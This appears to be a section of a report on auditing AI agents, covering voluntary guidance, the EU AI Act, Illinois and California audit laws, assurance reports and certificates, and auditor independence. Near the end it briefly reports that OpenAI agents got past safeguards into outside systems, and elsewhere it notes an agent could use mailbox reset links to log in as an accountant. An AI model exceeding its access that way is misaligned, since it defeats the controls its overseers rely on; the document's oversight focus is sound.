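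### Guidance and standards

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors released their guidance on May 1, 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the six authors. The guidance has no legal force, and it includes a disclaimer that readers should get their own professional advice. It has separate sections for those who design, develop, deploy and operate agents, so the invoice company can skip much of it.

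Some of the agencies' recommendations are easy to test. They advise organisations to compare their register of agents with the live agents periodically, and to make each agent prove its identity afresh before every privileged action. An auditor can ask to see the last comparison, then send the payment system an old proof of identity and check that the system rejects it. Other recommendations are too vague to test. For example, the company and the auditor could easily disagree about whether the company has done enough to "build AI literacy".

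Singapore's framework is also voluntary. IMDA published version 1.5 on May 20, 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on June 5. It covers agents that an organisation buys as well as those it builds. The framework has four parts: limiting risks at the outset, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping the people who work with the agent use it responsibly. Under the last part, the company should tell its clerks what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they are responsible for. An auditor could compare what the clerks were told with the agent's live permissions.

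NIST's control overlays could be the most useful contribution for auditors, but the ones for AI agents haven't been published. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and companies may. An overlay is a selection from this catalogue adapted to one kind of system. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. As of its October 20, 2026 update, it still described both as proposed and linked to no drafts. The only overlay text it offered was a January outline for predictive AI.

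In that update, NIST renamed the project, previously called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", after an executive order of September 29 directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Until the agent overlays appear, an auditor can use the catalogue's general controls on access and logging.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) is voluntary too, but it may matter more to a listed company. American law requires listed companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting, and most of them use COSO's framework to do it. An agent that pays invoices affects the accounts, so the company's financial auditors may examine it even though no AI law requires them to.

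COSO sorts uses of generative AI into eight types and lists the controls and evidence expected for each. The invoice agent fits two of them, automated transactions and multi-step tasks carried out by agents. Evidence for the second type includes a rulebook for routing work, simulation results, and change approvals. In COSO's example, an agent that assigns audit papers to reviewers sent a control test to a junior employee because somebody had mislabelled the staff's expertise. The company then added a second check for high-risk papers.

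COSO also explains how much evidence a company needs when a financial control involves AI. If the accountant approves a payment after looking only at the agent's match between the invoice and the purchase order, the company is relying on the AI. The company should then keep a record of the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose any samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. If the accountant repeats the matching herself, for every invoice or a sample, the company isn't relying on the AI in this sense and may need less evidence.

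A pass-or-fail result may also be too simple for a control that depends on a model. COSO expects companies to set acceptable ranges for several measures, such as accuracy, bias and data leakage. The payment system's $500 limit doesn't need a range, because the system either enforces it or doesn't.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, sets standards for their work. According to Bramwell's *ISACA Revamps IT Audit Framework* (2026), ISACA released the fifth edition of these standards in March 2026, the first update since 2020. ISACA's *Why ITAF 5 Matters* (2026) encourages auditors to test all of a company's transactions instead of a sample. For the invoice agent, a program could compare all 10,000 monthly payments with the approved limits and find any that broke one, but this wouldn't replace a direct test.

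ISACA also argues that effective controls are "no longer enough", because leaders want to know whether outcomes are reliable and fair. An auditor who agrees would have to test accuracy as well as permissions.

| Document | Legal force | Something an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and co-authors | None | Does the register match the live agents? |
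| IMDA's framework | None | Do users know what the agent can do? |
| NIST's agent overlays | None yet | Nothing until NIST publishes them |
| COSO's guidance | None directly, but listed companies must assess their financial controls | Does changing a payment threshold require more than one person's approval? |
| ISACA's framework | Professional standards for auditors | Did the auditor plan, perform and report the work properly? |

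### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its main duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Paying suppliers isn't a listed purpose, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants would be.

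Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Four of them are close to the subjects an auditor of agents would cover:

- **Risk management.** The provider must identify foreseeable risks, remove or reduce them through design where it can, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. It has to keep doing this for as long as the system is in use.
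- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically, so that people can trace what it did.
- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The system must reach a level appropriate to its purpose, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions. It must also withstand errors and attacks.

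The Act requires both controls and accuracy. A recruitment agent that could access only the application files and logged every action would probably still break the law if it mistakenly rejected a third of the qualified applicants. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy percentage, so an auditor would need a technical standard, or a justified target from the provider, to decide what level is appropriate.

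An organisation that only deploys a high-risk system has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

A deployer can become a provider without building anything. If a company buys a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants, it may take on the provider's duties, because it has given the agent a high-risk purpose that the maker didn't intend. A company can easily do this by accident, since a manager can change an agent's job by editing a few lines of instructions.

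These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, providers will be able to assess their own systems for most of the listed purposes, so a system may comply with the Act without an outsider having checked it.

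### Audit rules for AI developers

American states have concentrated on the companies that train the most advanced models. In July 2026, Illinois became the first to require independent audits of these companies. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the annual audits cover a developer's compliance with the law and the internal controls it uses to comply. They begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Similar laws in California and New York don't require such audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the Illinois law's most significant departure from the other two.

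The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the state's Senate passed, requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group earned over $500 million in the previous year. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

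An audit of this kind would be of limited help to the invoice company. It might show that the model's developer investigates serious incidents and controls who can release a model. It wouldn't cover the invoice agent's access to the mailbox or the payment system, and the largest possible loss from that agent is far below $1 billion. The law lists the subjects a developer's framework must cover, but the developer writes the framework itself, so an auditor could find that it had kept all its promises even if some were weak.

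Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, so a company that suffers a loss can't use it to sue the developer.

California took a different approach in two laws that its governor signed on September 9, 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 covers organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Registered auditors must also give their clients a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law, according to CalMatters' summary of AB 1405.

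Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law doesn't require anyone to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). MLex (2026) describes California's laws as a first step towards possible audit requirements.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit. The accord's value will depend on what the companies let the auditors examine and how much they publish.

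Most of these rules don't reach a company that only deploys an agent:

| Rule | Who has to act | Does it reach a company that only deploys an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, if the agent's purpose is high-risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of advanced models | No |
| California SB 813 | The state agency, and organisations that want its designation | No, but the company may hire one of them |
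| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | No, but the company may use the register to find one |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | No |

The invoice company still has to obey laws that aren't specific to AI, such as those on personal data and financial records. Its contracts with its bank, insurer or customers may also require an audit.

### Four kinds of assurance

Suppose the invoice company buys its agent from a vendor instead of building it. The vendor might offer a report or a certificate as evidence that the agent is safe, and the company could also use its own auditors. These types of assurance examine different things:

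| Type | What the assessor examines | Period | What a buyer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Whatever the audit plan covers, which can include live settings | Any, including the weeks before launch | The organisation's own auditors found what they reported, within that plan |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over security and any other topics the vendor includes, such as confidentiality | One date (Type 1) or several months (Type 2) | The controls had a suitable design on that date or, for Type 2, also operated effectively over the period |
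| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI, including its policies, roles and risk assessments | Three years, with yearly checks | The organisation has a process for managing AI that meets the standard |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A particular agent product, including its behaviour under attack | One year, with tests every quarter | The product met the standard in the form that the assessor tested |

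A buyer's internal auditors can examine the exact agent the buyer will use, with its real permissions, and can return after every change. Their work may therefore be the most relevant evidence the buyer can get. The vendor's internal audit is less useful because the buyer usually can't see the work behind it.

A SOC 2 report is an attestation, in which an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on whether controls meet published criteria. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are designed effectively, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively, so a buyer should normally ask for Type 2. The buyer should read more than the opinion, because a Type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests and any failures.

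SOC 2 wasn't written for AI agents. A SOC 2 report might show that an agent's vendor promptly removes former employees' logins, but not whether the agent can change a supplier's bank details. Lawyers writing in Data Protection Report say they might agree with a security vendor that SOC 2 isn't sufficient for evaluating AI controls. They suggest that an organisation ask what a system may do, what it may not do and how it enforces those limits.

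These reports also usually leave some controls to the customer, such as storing tokens safely. A hosting company could therefore get a good report while its customers stored powerful tokens in ordinary files, as PocketOS did.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. A certified vendor has shown an outside body that it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. Certification is evidence about the organisation, not any one agent. A vendor could follow its process and still accept a risk that the buyer wouldn't. The certificate may also cover only one office or product line, so the buyer has to check that it includes the team that makes the agent.

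AIUC-1 is the closest of these to a test of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance for AI agents, introduced it in 2025. An assessor reviews the vendor's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. But the buyer's agent may have different tools and permissions from the one they tested. If the testers used an agent that could only draft payments, the certificate provides no evidence about one that can release them.

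### Independence, competence and access

The organisation under audit usually pays for the audit. An auditor who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for a favourable result. The American laws reduce this problem but do not remove it. The Illinois General Assembly's text prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, as well as any payment that depends on the result. But the developer still selects the auditor and can replace it the following year.

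California's rules for designated organisations are similar. An organisation may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but it can't depend on that company for its operations or management. The state agency also has to decide how it will suspend or remove organisations, possibly for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor records. The risk of losing its designation gives an assessor a reason to be strict, whichever client is paying it.

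Internal auditors have a different problem, because their employer pays their salaries and they may have to criticise a senior colleague's project. Such criticism is easier if they report to the board instead of the head of accounts. ISACA also wants auditors to advise on AI projects before the company makes major decisions. Their advice could lead the company to add a limit on split payments before launch, when the change is easier to make. But an auditor who helped write the payment policy would later be checking her own work, so somebody else should audit it.

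An audit's scope can influence its result more than the choice of auditor. Suppose the head of accounts wants the invoice agent approved quickly and asks for an audit of "payment limits". The auditor could correctly confirm every limit in the payment system and never look at the mailbox, where password-reset links might let the agent log in as an accountant. The company can reduce this risk by having the board approve the scope and requiring the auditor to list everything the audit left out.

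The auditor also needs several kinds of expertise. An accountant may know how to test approvals but not how to read a policy written in Cedar, while a security tester may find a way round the gateway without knowing how payment fraud works. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. For the invoice agent, a small team with accounting and security skills would probably do better than a specialist in either one.

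Even an expert auditor can be misled if the company controls what she sees. An engineer could show her a screenshot of the $500 limit from the test copy, which may not match the live system. The auditor should have read-only access to the live settings, or watch as someone exports them. A thief could use the auditor's login to study the company's defences, so read-only access should expire when the audit ends.

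Illinois gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits could make it hard for auditors to keep enough evidence for others to check their conclusions. The text refers to materials but does not specify whether auditors may inspect or test live systems.

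### Can a certificate create false confidence?

Critics argue that a certificate can make an agent look safer than the evidence justifies. One reason is that buyers often see only whether a vendor passed, not how hard it was to pass. Suppose 70% of vendors have sound controls. If a strict assessor passes 95% of the sound vendors and 10% of the others, about 96% of those that pass are sound. If a lenient assessor passes 95% of the sound vendors and 90% of the others, the share is

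(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 0.71

The lenient certificate provides almost no information, because 70% of vendors were sound to begin with. A buyer who treats the two certificates alike will trust the lenient one far too much.

Certificates and reports also go out of date. A SOC 2 report might cover January to June, come out in August and reach a buyer in November. If the vendor replaced the agent's model in July, the report contains no evidence about the model the buyer will use.

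A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to do some of these audits well. NetChoice (2026), an internet trade association that opposed the Illinois bill, argued that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of advanced models, yet companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice has an interest in avoiding regulation, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably.

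This objection is stronger for some parts of an audit than for others. Auditors have tested approvals, access rights and records for decades, and the same methods work on an agent's permissions. Estimating the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe is much harder. The Illinois audit mainly covers whether the developer followed the law and has adequate internal controls, which is closer to familiar audit work. But the auditor may still have to judge whether the developer's risk assessments were adequate, and there may be little agreement on how to do that.

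California could help by setting criteria for assessors, but its deadline is January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois requirement begins. The first auditors in Illinois may have to choose their methods before California has decided what makes an assessor competent.

Supporters of outside audits reply that the alternative is to trust the companies' own accounts. MLex reports that policymakers increasingly don't want AI companies to grade their own safety, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got past safeguards and into outside systems. An imperfect audit may also lead a company to fix problems before the auditor arrives. That helps even if buyers learn little from the certificate, but it depends on the company expecting a strict examination.

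Laws and standards can also limit how much people infer from a good audit result. Under SB 813, a court may consider an audit as evidence when someone sues over harm from an AI system, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The state agency must also announce that it doesn't endorse any AI system by publishing its criteria. Without rules like these, a company might pay for the easiest audit as protection against lawsuits.

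Buyers can protect themselves by asking for the full report, comparing its scope and dates with the agent they plan to use, and requiring the vendor to tell them about major changes. They also have to test whatever the report leaves out. The invoice company could accept a vendor's SOC 2 report as evidence of how the vendor manages its employees' logins, but it should still try to release $500.01 from its own payment system.
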